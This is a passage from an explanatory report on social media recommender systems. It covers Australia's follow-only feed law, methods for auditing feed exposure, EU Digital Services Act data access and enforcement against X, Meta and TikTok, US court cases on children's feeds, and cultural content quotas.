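GeekRadar reports that the law lets the minister specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls must work. The Liberal Party had objected to this power in the September draft, saying that the law itself did not guarantee the choice ministers were promising. The objection is fair, since a later minister could write weaker rules. Punto Informatico's *Ban per algoritmi e chatbot AI in Australia con multe pesanti* reports that the law takes effect 12 months after royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into law, so the duty should apply from late 2027.

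According to UA.News, the government wants the rules to require that the follow-only feed be as convenient as the recommended one, that the setting be visible, and that the user's choice persist after they leave the app. These conditions would rule out the design that Bits of Freedom challenged. The maximum penalty for breaching the wider duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

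Catherine Page Jeffery, who studies young people's online habits at the University of Sydney, asks in ABC Color's *Desconectar el algoritmo* (2026) how anyone will know whether platforms respect users' choices. The law partly answers this by letting regulators use fake accounts to investigate platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*. Regulators can easily use a fake account to check whether a setting is still there the next morning, but they will find it harder to tell from outside whether the platform is using a personal profile to order the posts of followed accounts.

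An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* (2026) objects that an all-or-nothing choice leaves little room for people who want a few recommendations among the posts they follow. The expert adds that the draft could allow for this. One way would be a slider from 0% to 100% recommended posts.

### Should ranking be off until someone asks for it?

Some campaigners wanted Australia to go further. More than 15,000 people signed an open letter from Fix Our Feeds, a campaign run by Teach Us Consent founder Chanel Contos, asking for recommendations to be voluntary. The Greens supported a similar rule that would require platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone algorithmic content, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. The government rejected an opt-in default.

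Contos told ABC Color that 63% of respondents to a poll of her Instagram followers knew someone whom algorithms had radicalised. People who follow a campaigner on this subject are unlikely to be typical, so the poll is weak evidence of how common radicalisation is. The argument for consent doesn't depend on the poll, because people can reasonably want to be asked before a company studies their behaviour, even if the resulting feed does them no harm.

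An Irish bill would ban video platforms from using profiling-based recommenders for adults who haven't opted in, and would require the platforms to offer those adults alternatives, according to People Before Profit's *Online Safety (Recommender Algorithms) Bill 2025 Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). The bill would prohibit recommender algorithms altogether for anyone under 18 or of unknown age.

An opt-in rule would change the feeds of people who close the pop-up box without choosing, so it would affect far more feeds than an opt-out rule. It would also make the government's choice of default matter more. If that default were a list of the most popular videos, many people who had never thought about the question would start watching the same things.

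### Many rankers or one

The best argument for user control is that it removes a single point of failure. If one company ranks everyone's feed, one badly chosen ranking weight or one determined owner can affect the whole population. With hundreds of independent rankers, an idea ranked low by one can still reach people through others.

The model by Qiu and colleagues gives a rough sense of how much this could help. With 100 users, one shared source and both trust values at 0.11, the product that determines lock-in is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, just above the threshold of 1. Splitting the users into ten separate groups of ten, each with its own source, lowers the product in each group to 10 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.121.

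But people may trust a feed they picked more than one they were given, and a small feed may learn more from each subscriber. If both trust values rose to 0.32, ten users would again be enough to cross the threshold, since 10 × 0.1024 = 1.02. Each group could then become certain of a different mistake. If people can move between groups, this would still be better than everyone sharing the same mistake, because other beliefs would remain somewhere in the population.

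Users who control their feeds may not want to see opposing views. Alice could subscribe to a feed of only blue posts and lose the 5% of green posts that the engagement ranking still showed her. The studies of stated preferences described earlier have mixed results on whether people shut out the other side when they can, and people's choices probably depend on which feeds are available. A feed of civil, well-argued criticism might attract some people who avoid opponents because they find them insulting.

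User control also tends to help most where lock-in is least likely. People who suspect that their feed has narrowed their views can look for another feed, but people who have become certain of their views have no reason to switch and may use the new controls to filter out the last opposing views. A platform could add a little variety to every feed regardless of what the user chose, but that would take control away from the user.

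If switching X's algorithm on changes people more than switching it off changes them back, an opt-out will do less for long-standing users than for new ones, and the best time to offer it is when someone opens their first account, before a recommender has influenced whom they follow. Australia's rule covers that moment, and its ban on social media for under-16s should in principle prevent anyone from having received years of recommendations by then. But The Standard's *Australia parliament backs law imposing massive new fines for big tech* cites data from the parental-control app Qustodio showing that under-16s used Instagram and TikTok more despite the ban.

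## Exposure audits and access to platform data

An exposure audit measures what a recommender shows to which users. People who choose a feed need this information, as do regulators who order a platform to respect that choice. Auditors can work from outside the company, using test accounts or volunteers, or from inside, using its records.

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
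| Automated test accounts | How a feed responds to behaviour the researchers control | Whether real people behave that way |
| Counterfactual bots | Whether following recommendations leads to different content from a real person's own choices | Whether earlier recommendations influenced those choices |
| Data donation | What a real person watched or clicked, sometimes over years | Often, what else the feed offered |
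| Browser extensions | What a feed offered a real person and how they responded | Most phone use |
| Audits of published code | Which rules a platform applies | What people see as a result |
| Experiments inside the platform | What a ranking change causes | Questions the company won't test |

### Test accounts

Researchers can use software to run test accounts, often called sockpuppets. They can program an account to watch only videos about one political party, for example, and record what the feed shows next. They have to repeat each test because YouTube gives different recommendations even to accounts with identical histories.

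A test account alone can't show that a recommender makes people's viewing more extreme. Suppose an account that follows every recommendation ends up watching 30% partisan videos. A person with the same history who ignored the recommendations might have watched 40%, in which case following them would have lowered the partisan share. Records of real viewing also lack this comparison, since they show what people clicked on but not what they would have watched without recommendations.

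### Counterfactual bots

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined the two approaches. They took real viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans and had four logged-in bots replay each history they selected:

1. All four bots watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each.
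2. The control bot went on to watch that person's next 60 videos.
3. The other three followed recommendations for 60 videos. One always played the top "up next" video, one picked at random from the sidebar and one picked at random from the homepage.
4. The researchers scored how partisan the videos were and calculated the difference:

gap = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of a recommendation-following bot's videos

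For example, if the control bot's videos averaged 0.16 and the "up next" bot's averaged 0.10, the gap would be 0.06. A positive gap means the person chose more partisan videos than the recommender would have led them to.

The researchers used the histories of 32 centrist viewers and 93 people who watched a lot of far-right content. Following recommendations led to less partisan viewing under all three rules. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the number of far-right videos in a person's history. Thirty more far-right videos widened the gap by 0.06 to 0.09, about one standard deviation of the partisanship scores. The results were similar for far-left viewers, and for bots that also subscribed to a person's favourite channels.

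YouTube's recommender therefore seems to have had a moderating effect, at least after the company changed it in 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences. But the histories came from people who had already been exposed to YouTube's recommendations, which may have helped form those preferences. The bots also can't be persuaded by anything they watch. So the method can show which way a recommender pulls someone now, but it can't rule out that earlier recommendations shaped what they like.

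A second experiment comes closer to testing lock-in. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still offered a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

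Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this delay the recommender's "forgetting time". If it is short, the system soon stops recommending the old content to someone who changes their mind, but that doesn't show how likely people are to change their minds. The bots watched months' worth of videos in two or three days, and YouTube's recommendations might adjust differently at a normal viewing pace.

### Records from real users, code and experiments

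In the EU, people can ask a platform for a copy of their personal data and donate it to researchers. The copies are often incomplete. Stravato Emes (2026) points out in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See* that TikTok's copies list links and times but don't include the videos. Once a link expires, researchers can no longer tell what the person watched.

Users' records can also reveal gaps in what a platform publishes. In its decision against X, the European Commission (2026) cited a study of 31,362 ads shown to 151 people in France. Searches of X's public ad archive found only 58% of a random sample of those ads, though the archive should have contained them all. Nobody could have identified the missing ads from the archive alone. The same kind of check works for posts.

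Browser extensions can record posts a person scrolled past as well as those they clicked on. They provided much of the evidence on X's feed described earlier, and some also reorder feeds for experiments.

Published code shows how a platform combines its predictions. X's 2025 release had gaps, but even a complete release would not show what people see, because that also depends on the trained model and each user's data.

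Experiments inside a platform give the clearest evidence of cause and effect, because the company can change the feeds of thousands of randomly chosen people on every device they use. Outsiders can rarely run such experiments without the company's permission. Stravato Emes adds that even complete platform data shows only what a system did and not how it affected people. Researchers need surveys to find out whether anyone's beliefs changed.

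### Who can get data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators demand data from very large platforms and gives researchers two ways to get it.

| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Data anyone can reach through the platform's interface | Internal data, including data on how recommendations work |
| Who decides | The platform | A national regulator |
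| Must applicants belong to a research organisation? | No | Yes |
| Available since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

In both cases, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to protect the data, and use it to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. The data must be necessary and proportionate for their project. Applicants for non-public data must also disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, guidance from Croatia's regulator, HAKOM.

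Researchers could apply for non-public data only after the European Commission issued detailed rules, known as a delegated act. *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2025) explains that these rules cover data formats, documentation and what platforms must publish to help researchers apply. The published information matters because outsiders can't easily request internal data they don't know exists.

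Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide, sets out the procedure for requesting platform data. Researchers apply through an online portal to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform is based, which for most large platforms is Ireland. If they apply in their own country, the regulator there makes an initial assessment and forwards the application. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether the applicants qualify and, if they do, sends the platform a reasoned request for the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request and may go through mediation with the regulator. The regulator can withdraw access if the researchers stop meeting the conditions.

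Data access for vetted researchers has produced little so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the latest official count, in the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson wrote in June that the Irish regulator had not yet issued a request to any platform and had reportedly rejected one application.

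Researchers must first consider whether public data would be enough. Windwehr (2026) reports in *Geschichten aus dem DSC-Beirat* that researchers in Germany withdrew most of the first nine applications because they could request the same data through the public route. Windwehr adds that public access works unevenly at best, so some of them may have left a slow application process only to find that they can't reliably get the data.

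Article 40 may also help researchers study AI assistants. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that the DSA now covers ChatGPT as a search engine. Because chatbot conversations are private, access to the company's own data could matter even more for studying chatbots than for studying feeds.

### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. This was the Commission's first fine under the DSA. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the findings. For five months after the duty to provide access began, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X rejected researchers for being outside the EU, gave successful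 applicants too little data, and banned them from scraping (using software to collect data from public pages). During this time, it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

Researchers have also sued for access to platform data. On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit, access to public data without quotas so that it could study risks before Hungary's elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling lets researchers sue where they are based. An earlier case failed because the organisation waited too long to bring it.

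X has since promised to provide free access, process applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. The Commission accepted this plan in July 2026, although the board of national regulators had judged it insufficient (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to carry it out and must then submit an independent audit. The legal dispute is still before the court. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) reports that one public tracker of applications to X listed no researchers who had been granted direct access.

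In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). It said their procedures were burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. Meta disagreed with the findings. The Independent's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules* reports that TikTok said the DSA's transparency duties conflicted with EU privacy law and asked regulators to explain how to reconcile them. The EU's data protection authorities adopted general guidance on how the two laws fit together in September 2026.

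### What approved researchers still can't see

In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how complete the data is that platforms provide through research APIs, the interfaces approved researchers use to request data. They recorded more than 4,000 posts recommended to two test accounts, one on Instagram during the 2024 US election and one on TikTok during the 2025 German election, and then searched for those posts through the APIs. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts.

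Meta used to give full access only to Instagram posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which excluded 49% of the posts the test account had seen. It has since lowered the limit to 100 followers, which would exclude only 2.5%. Accounts below the old limit supplied almost half the recommended posts, which is some good news about lock-in because it means people without a large following could still reach strangers.

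Missing posts are a bigger problem for studies that last years. By early March 2025, 23% of the TikTok posts were no longer available. Among political posts, 46% had disappeared, compared with 21% of the others. TikTok also requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything that its API no longer returns. A research team that followed this rule for ten years would lose its record of the arguments that had disappeared, which it would need to detect lock-in.

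The APIs also omit details about the posts they return. For one post, Instagram sent 236 data fields to a browser but returned only 100 through the API. Some of the missing fields appeared to show whether the platform had reduced the post's reach, though Bekavac and Mayer had to infer this from the field names.

X's promises don't solve these problems. In *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) note that X has offered "appropriate volumes" of data without defining the phrase. They want the auditor to compare X's data with what users see, instead of just checking that an application process exists.

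### What to measure for lock-in

Most audits describe a feed over a few days or weeks, which is too short to detect lock-in. To detect it, an audit would have to measure three kinds of change over several years.

A simple measure of individual diversity is the chance that two posts drawn at random from one person's feed take different positions. To measure collective diversity, researchers could draw the posts from two different people's feeds. In the earlier example, the recommender takes four listeners who each listen to a different band and moves them all to the same two bands. Individual diversity rises from 0% to about 50% while collective diversity falls from 100% to 50%, so an audit that measured only individual diversity would show an improvement.

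Researchers should compare periods of equal length, such as four weeks each spring, to avoid the problem with running totals in the study by Barlacchi and colleagues.

To measure how fast new ideas spread, researchers could record how long a new argument takes to reach 10% of people outside the group where it started. They would have to include arguments that never reach 10%, because an average of only those that do would make the platform look more open than it is. Faster spread isn't always better, because some new ideas are false rumours. It would also be useful to measure how often people see a serious objection to a claim they have just liked or shared.

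**Recovery.** If a feed changes and then changes back, what people see may or may not return to normal. Researchers can calculate the share of the effect that has disappeared:

recovery = 1 − (gap some time after the reversal ÷ gap just before the reversal)

A recovery of 1 means the effect has gone, and 0 means all of it remains. The forgetting-time experiment measured something similar for bots, but an audit of real people would also capture the accounts they had started to follow and any changes in what they chose to read.

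### An illustrative audit

The following design and all its numbers are invented. It develops the follow-up to the X experiment suggested earlier, in which people switch the algorithm on and then off again.

Researchers recruit 9,000 adults who have just joined a platform that offers both a ranked and a chronological feed, and randomly assign them to three groups of 3,000:

- The first group uses the chronological feed for two years.
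- The second uses the ranked feed for one year and the chronological feed for the next.
- The third uses the ranked feed for two years.

Software on volunteers' devices records the posts they see during one week of every month. The researchers track all the measures above and survey people's beliefs every six months. Their main measure is the share of people who see a serious objection to a political claim within 30 days of liking or sharing it. They expect half the volunteers to drop out, leaving 1,500 in each group.

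Before the study begins, the researchers publish a decision rule. It concerns the gap between the first two groups at the end of the second year, when both have been using the chronological feed for at least 12 months:

- If the 95% confidence interval excludes zero and at least half of the first-year gap remains, the effect has persisted.
- If the whole interval lies within five percentage points of zero, exposure has recovered.
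- Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and the study continues for another year.

Suppose the results are:

| Share who see a serious objection | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological throughout | 40% | 40% |
| Ranked, then chronological | 30% | 34% |
| Ranked throughout | 30% | 28% |

The gap between the first two groups falls from 10 points to 6, so recovery is 1 − 6/10 = 40%. With 1,500 people in each group, the confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about 2.5 to 9.5 points. The interval excludes zero, and more than half of the original gap remains, so under the rule the effect has persisted.

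The gap still wouldn't establish lock-in, because it might close in the third year or be easy to reverse. The researchers could next ask a random half of the second group to unfollow the accounts they had added during their year on the ranked feed. If that closed the gap, the platform could offer everyone a simple way to clear the list of accounts they follow. If it didn't, the researchers would look more closely at the survey answers and at what people chose to read.

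Like the earlier field experiments, this design would miss effects that reach everyone, such as a ranking that discourages creators from writing objections. To detect those, researchers would have to compare whole countries or periods. Australia's feed-choice rules should apply from late 2027, so researchers who began recording Australian feeds now would have a baseline for such a comparison.

### Practical limits

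The audit would create a two-year record of thousands of people's political interests, which could harm them if it leaked. The software could label posts on each person's device and send the researchers only the totals. That would protect privacy better, but nobody could correct the labels later. If the researchers used a language model to label the posts, they would have to keep the same version throughout, since a new version could make it look as though the feeds had changed.

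Paying each volunteer €5 a month would cost up to €1.08 million over two years, before salaries or software.

Phones are harder to study than computers. The experiments by Hosseinmardi and colleagues used histories from desktop computers only, and most browser extensions don't work inside mobile apps. Volunteers can record their phone screens, but this may capture private messages. A platform's own logs would be safer and more complete.

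The platform will probably change during the study. Stravato Emes notes that enforcement cases take one to three years, by which time the system researchers studied may no longer exist. The illustrative audit could also run the same set of test accounts every month. A sudden shift in all of their feeds would suggest a change in the platform's ranking or in the news, rather than in the volunteers.

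Researchers can run some of these experiments without the platform's help, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. But finding thousands of new users would be difficult without that help, and Article 40 lets researchers access data but not decide which feed people get.

It may be cheaper to start with platforms' own long-running tests of chronological feeds. Vetted researchers could apply under Article 40(4) for anonymised records from these tests and compare what the users in them saw with what everyone else saw. The records probably wouldn't show what people believed, but they could show whether the two groups' feeds diverged over the years, and whether the difference disappeared after a test ended.

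## What the law can require of a recommender

The European Commission can use the DSA to make a platform change its recommender, whereas researchers who find that a feed has narrowed what people see can only publish the result. In 2026 the Commission told TikTok and Meta that they probably need to redesign their recommenders because of harm to users' wellbeing. Some American states have passed stricter rules for children and are defending them in court, because the US Constitution may protect the way a company arranges posts. Other laws make streaming services carry and promote local culture. None of these laws mentions lock-in, so they help with it only if measures meant for other harms also reduce it.

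### From a duty to a redesign

Article 27 of the DSA requires the least of platforms. All but the smallest must explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their ranking and why. A platform could comply by writing that it shows people posts similar to those they have watched and liked. That would be true, but users wouldn't learn that a reply counts ten times as much as a like, and the feed would stay the same.

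Articles 34 and 35 go much further, but they apply only to the very large platforms. At least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services. The law groups the risks under four headings:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of information, media pluralism and children's rights
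- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental wellbeing, and gender-based violence

Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, and its list of examples includes testing and adapting recommender systems. The DSA doesn't define a good ranking. Each company chooses its own measures, and the Commission judges whether they are enough.

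If the Commission suspects that a company has broken the law, it opens formal proceedings and can demand internal documents. It then sends the company preliminary findings. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing while the Commission consults the board of national regulators, as IT-Online describes. The case can end with commitments from the company that the Commission makes binding, or with a decision that the company broke the law and a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The company can challenge that decision in the EU's courts.

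A single fine might cost a company less than a redesign. If a new ranking reduced its worldwide revenue by 3% a year, the loss would match the maximum fine after two years. But the Commission can also charge a company that ignores a decision up to 5% of its average daily turnover for every day of delay, so refusing indefinitely would cost more than complying.

### The two sets of findings against TikTok

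The Commission began investigating TikTok in February 2024 and has since issued separate findings on two parts of its design.

| | 6 February 2026 | 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Compulsive use | "Rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image |
| Safeguards the Commission considers ineffective | Screen-time tools and parental controls | Diversified recommendations and user controls such as "not interested" |
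| Changes it wants | Phase out features such as infinite scroll, add effective screen-time breaks, adapt the recommender | Rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make controls easier to use, test the algorithm regularly |

The February case is about how long people use TikTok. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), in its risk assessment TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission's preliminary view was also that users could easily dismiss the screen-time reminders and that parents needed time and skill to set up the controls. It based these views partly on TikTok's internal data.

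The November case is closer to lock-in because it concerns a feedback loop. In the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the problem is that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. SCL, a British society for technology law, reports that TikTok already tries to vary its recommendations, but the Commission thinks people still see similar videos too often. SCL also reports the Commission's view that the "not interested" button may not be enough to change a feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a direct request to see less.

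Suppose a platform scores each video by adding the share of it a user will probably watch to the chance of a like, then subtracting twice the chance of a "not interested" click. A teenager tends to watch sad videos to the end but sometimes asks for fewer of them.

| | Share watched | Chance of a like | Chance of "not interested" | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad video | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.75 | −0.15 |
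| Cooking video | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

The sad video ranks first when the score includes viewing time, despite her "not interested" clicks. The platform could put the cooking video first by removing viewing time from the score, or by keeping it and raising the weight of "not interested" from 2 to about 4. Neither change would help if she also liked the sad videos. With a 0.30 chance of a like, the sad video would score 0.10 without viewing time and still rank first.

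Dropping viewing time therefore helps people whose feeds are full of things they watch but don't want. It would do little for Alice, who does want her blue posts. It would also leave the recommender with sparser signals, mostly from the people who press buttons, because people watch far more videos than they like or share.

Regular testing may be the most useful of the proposed changes for reducing lock-in, if the tests measure the right thing. For example, TikTok could measure its feed's "forgetting time", as researchers have done for YouTube.

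TikTok denies both sets of findings. In February it called them "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to The Journal, an Irish news site. In November, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, it said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users already had direct control over what they saw. The findings remain preliminary, as do the Commission's July findings on the protection of minors, which Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* mentions.

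The Commission took almost 33 months after opening the investigation to reach its preliminary view on rabbit holes. A TikTok user who was 14 at the start was nearly 17 by then, and TikTok had not been required to change its feed.

### Meta, and a harm the law doesn't name

On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued similar preliminary findings on addictive design against Facebook and Instagram. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". A separate investigation into rabbit holes on both platforms continues.

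Slaughter and May, a London law firm, objects that the DSA does not define or prohibit addictive design. It thinks the Commission is using a vague law to redesign products, and that the creators and advertisers who fund the platforms could suffer first. It also notes that the EU was already planning a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive features.

The objection is stronger on the harm than on the remedy. A company reading the DSA in 2022 could hardly have known that infinite scroll might violate it, but Article 35 lists changes to a recommender as a possible measure, so the company could have expected that regulators might ask for them.

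"Less engagement-oriented" also leaves Meta a lot of freedom. The company could give more weight to survey questions that predict whether people will return, which would serve much the same business goal. If the Commission wanted something else, it would have to say what Meta should optimise for, which it has so far avoided.

### When a feed counts as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from restricting speech, and companies argue that choosing and ordering posts is speech. The US Supreme Court partly supported them in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws limiting how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but it explained that the First Amendment can protect a company that compiles other people's speech, much as it protects a newspaper editor. It also said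 that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance.

The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to what users do online, without regard to any content standards.

California's Senate Bill 976, passed in 2024, has become the main test of what the law can require of a recommender. It bars platforms from using information about a minor to select or rank posts in that minor's feed without a parent's consent. Platforms may still use the minor's explicit requests, such as a choice to see a particular creator's posts. If a parent allows a personalised feed, the platform must also provide a time limit, set to an hour a day unless the parent changes it.

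The industry group NetChoice challenged the law before most of it took effect. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, blocked a rule that would have hidden the number of likes from minors by default, but left the feed restrictions in place. It said judges would have to examine each company's algorithm. An algorithm is more likely to count as expression the more it carries out human editorial directions, while one that merely gives people what they appear to want "probably is not expressive".

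Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately and described how their systems work. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the feed restrictions. His *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) calls a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Davila reasoned that a platform expresses a view when it bans hate speech, but not when its algorithm recommends cat videos, because the company's leaders haven't decided that cats are good.

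The mirror is a misleading description of recommenders. According to the order itself, Meta combines predictions of likes, comments and completed videos into one score, as X does, and someone has to choose the weights. When X cut its reply weight, the same users with the same interests would have seen different posts. A recommender might also change the people who use it, which a mirror doesn't do, and that possibility is the reason to worry about feedback loops.

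The ruling doesn't depend entirely on the metaphor, though. The companies had argued that their employees make expressive choices, such as setting engagement as the goal. Davila replied that choosing to maximise engagement doesn't convey a message, even if humans make the choice. The weight a recommender gives to replies can therefore have large effects on what people read without being speech that the First Amendment protects.

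If higher courts accept this reasoning, a state could probably limit personalisation based on behaviour. It would have much more trouble requiring a platform to show a fair mix of political views, because that looks like the ideological balancing the Supreme Court rejected. A company that chose to promote civil or well-argued posts would also have a better claim to protection than one that ranked purely by engagement, since its ranking would follow human judgments about content. States might therefore be able to restrict the feeds that worry Lamerton but not require the bridging or diversity that could replace them.

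The ruling may also affect who is liable when feeds cause harm. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, a feed that only mirrors its users should get this protection, while a feed that adds something of the company's own should get First Amendment protection instead. Platforms could end up with neither protection. The day after Davila's order, a New Mexico court found that Section 230 did not cover Meta's algorithms and engagement features.

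The California case is still undecided. Later in August, Davila refused to suspend the law during the appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that the companies have asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend it, and that California has answered that personalised feeds are addictive and harm children. The court will probably hear the appeal in spring 2027. From 1 January 2027, platforms must apply the restrictions to everyone they haven't reasonably determined to be an adult, so some adults who don't prove their age may also lose personalised feeds.

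### Florida's limits on accounts

Florida's H.B. 3 bars children under 14 from opening accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent for those aged 14 and 15. The law covers platforms that many young people use heavily and that combine algorithms with at least one feature such as autoplay or infinite scroll.

On 14 October 2026 a three-judge panel of the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, unanimously lifted an order that had blocked Florida's law barring young children from social media. CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14* quotes the judges' view that the law affects speech, but probably "in a content-neutral manner". According to The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*, Judge Kevin Newsom pointed out that Donald Trump's platform, Truth Social,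 was as likely to fall under the law as Instagram.

Davila found that personalised feeds were not expressive, so California had no restriction on speech to justify. The Eleventh Circuit instead accepted that H.B. 3 restricts speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which a law can pass if it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026) explains that a law aimed at particular content would have faced a stricter test. The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning could matter to legislators elsewhere because it might save a feed law even if the Ninth Circuit decides that feeds are speech.

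The ruling isn't final, since the case now returns to the trial court. An earlier panel voted 2–1 to let Florida start enforcing the law in November 2025. WLRN's *Florida gets OK to enforce social media law banning kids under 14* (2025) reports that the dissenting judge, Robin Rosenbaum, objected that platforms would also have to demand identification from adults, which could discourage them from speaking about private or political matters.

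### What opponents say about children's feeds

Most of the lawsuits concern the companies' right to speak. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that teenagers' rights are at stake too. Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, describes a brief in which EFF, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation argue that teenagers should not need their parents' permission to see recommended posts from other users.

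This objection bears directly on lock-in. A 15-year-old in a very uniform town may know nobody who disagrees with the local view, and a feed limited to accounts she has chosen could consist mostly of posts from her neighbours. She might first find a different opinion through a recommendation. Under SB 976, her parents decide whether she gets recommendations, and they may be the people whose beliefs she would otherwise question. On the other hand, a teenager who reaches 18 without years of personalised ranking will have had less time to follow accounts that an algorithm suggested.

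California has since gone further with Assembly Bill 1709, which bars platforms from offering recommended content and autoplay to people under 16. TikTok says this applies even if their parents agree. Google, Meta and TikTok sued on 4 November 2026. Meta accuses the state of making itself "the editor, curator and controller of online speech", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). TikTok gives the example of a mother who could no longer let her daughter discover musicians and science teachers through the feed, even within the 30-minute daily limit she has set.

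TikTok's example is a good argument against a total ban, although most parents may not supervise their children's feeds so closely. It is a weaker argument against SB 976, because that law would let this mother consent to her child's feed.

Lawsuits have also changed platform designs without any new law. Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle claims by California and other states. According to the Los Angeles Times, it will also hide likes and reactions, mute notifications during school hours and limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, among other changes. These changes affect how long teenagers spend on the apps and what they see around a post, but not how the recommender ranks posts.

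### Quotas for local culture

Cultural rules come closer to controlling what companies recommend. A 2018 revision of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires on-demand video services to reserve at least 30% of their catalogues for European works and give those works prominence. The rule covers services such as Netflix but not videos that people upload to YouTube or TikTok. It remains in force, and the directive requires the Commission to evaluate its effects by 19 December 2026.

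The 30% share applies to titles, not viewing. Suppose a service meets the quota exactly, but only 5% of the titles on its opening screen are European. If 80% of viewing starts from that screen and the rest from the wider catalogue, and people are equally likely to choose any title they see, European works get 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% of viewing. Adding European films to the catalogue would barely change this. Raising their share of the opening screen to 30% would triple it, but only if people were as willing to click on European titles as on others. The prominence rule therefore matters more than the share, but it is much vaguer, and a service might satisfy it with a special section that few people open.

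Canada's Online Streaming Act, in force since April 2023, lets the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, require services to make Canadian programmes easy to discover. The CRTC can set the result a company must achieve, but the law forbids it from ordering the company to use a specific algorithm or source code. The regulator dealt with funding first, telling large streaming services in 2024 to pay 5% of their Canadian revenue towards local content. Several of them challenged the order in court. The CRTC held hearings in 2025 that also covered discoverability.

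Quebec passed its own law in December 2025. It establishes a right to discover French-language cultural content online and covers both streaming platforms and makers of connected devices such as smart televisions. The government can set the required amount of French-language content by regulation, so the law's effect on recommendations depends largely on those rules.

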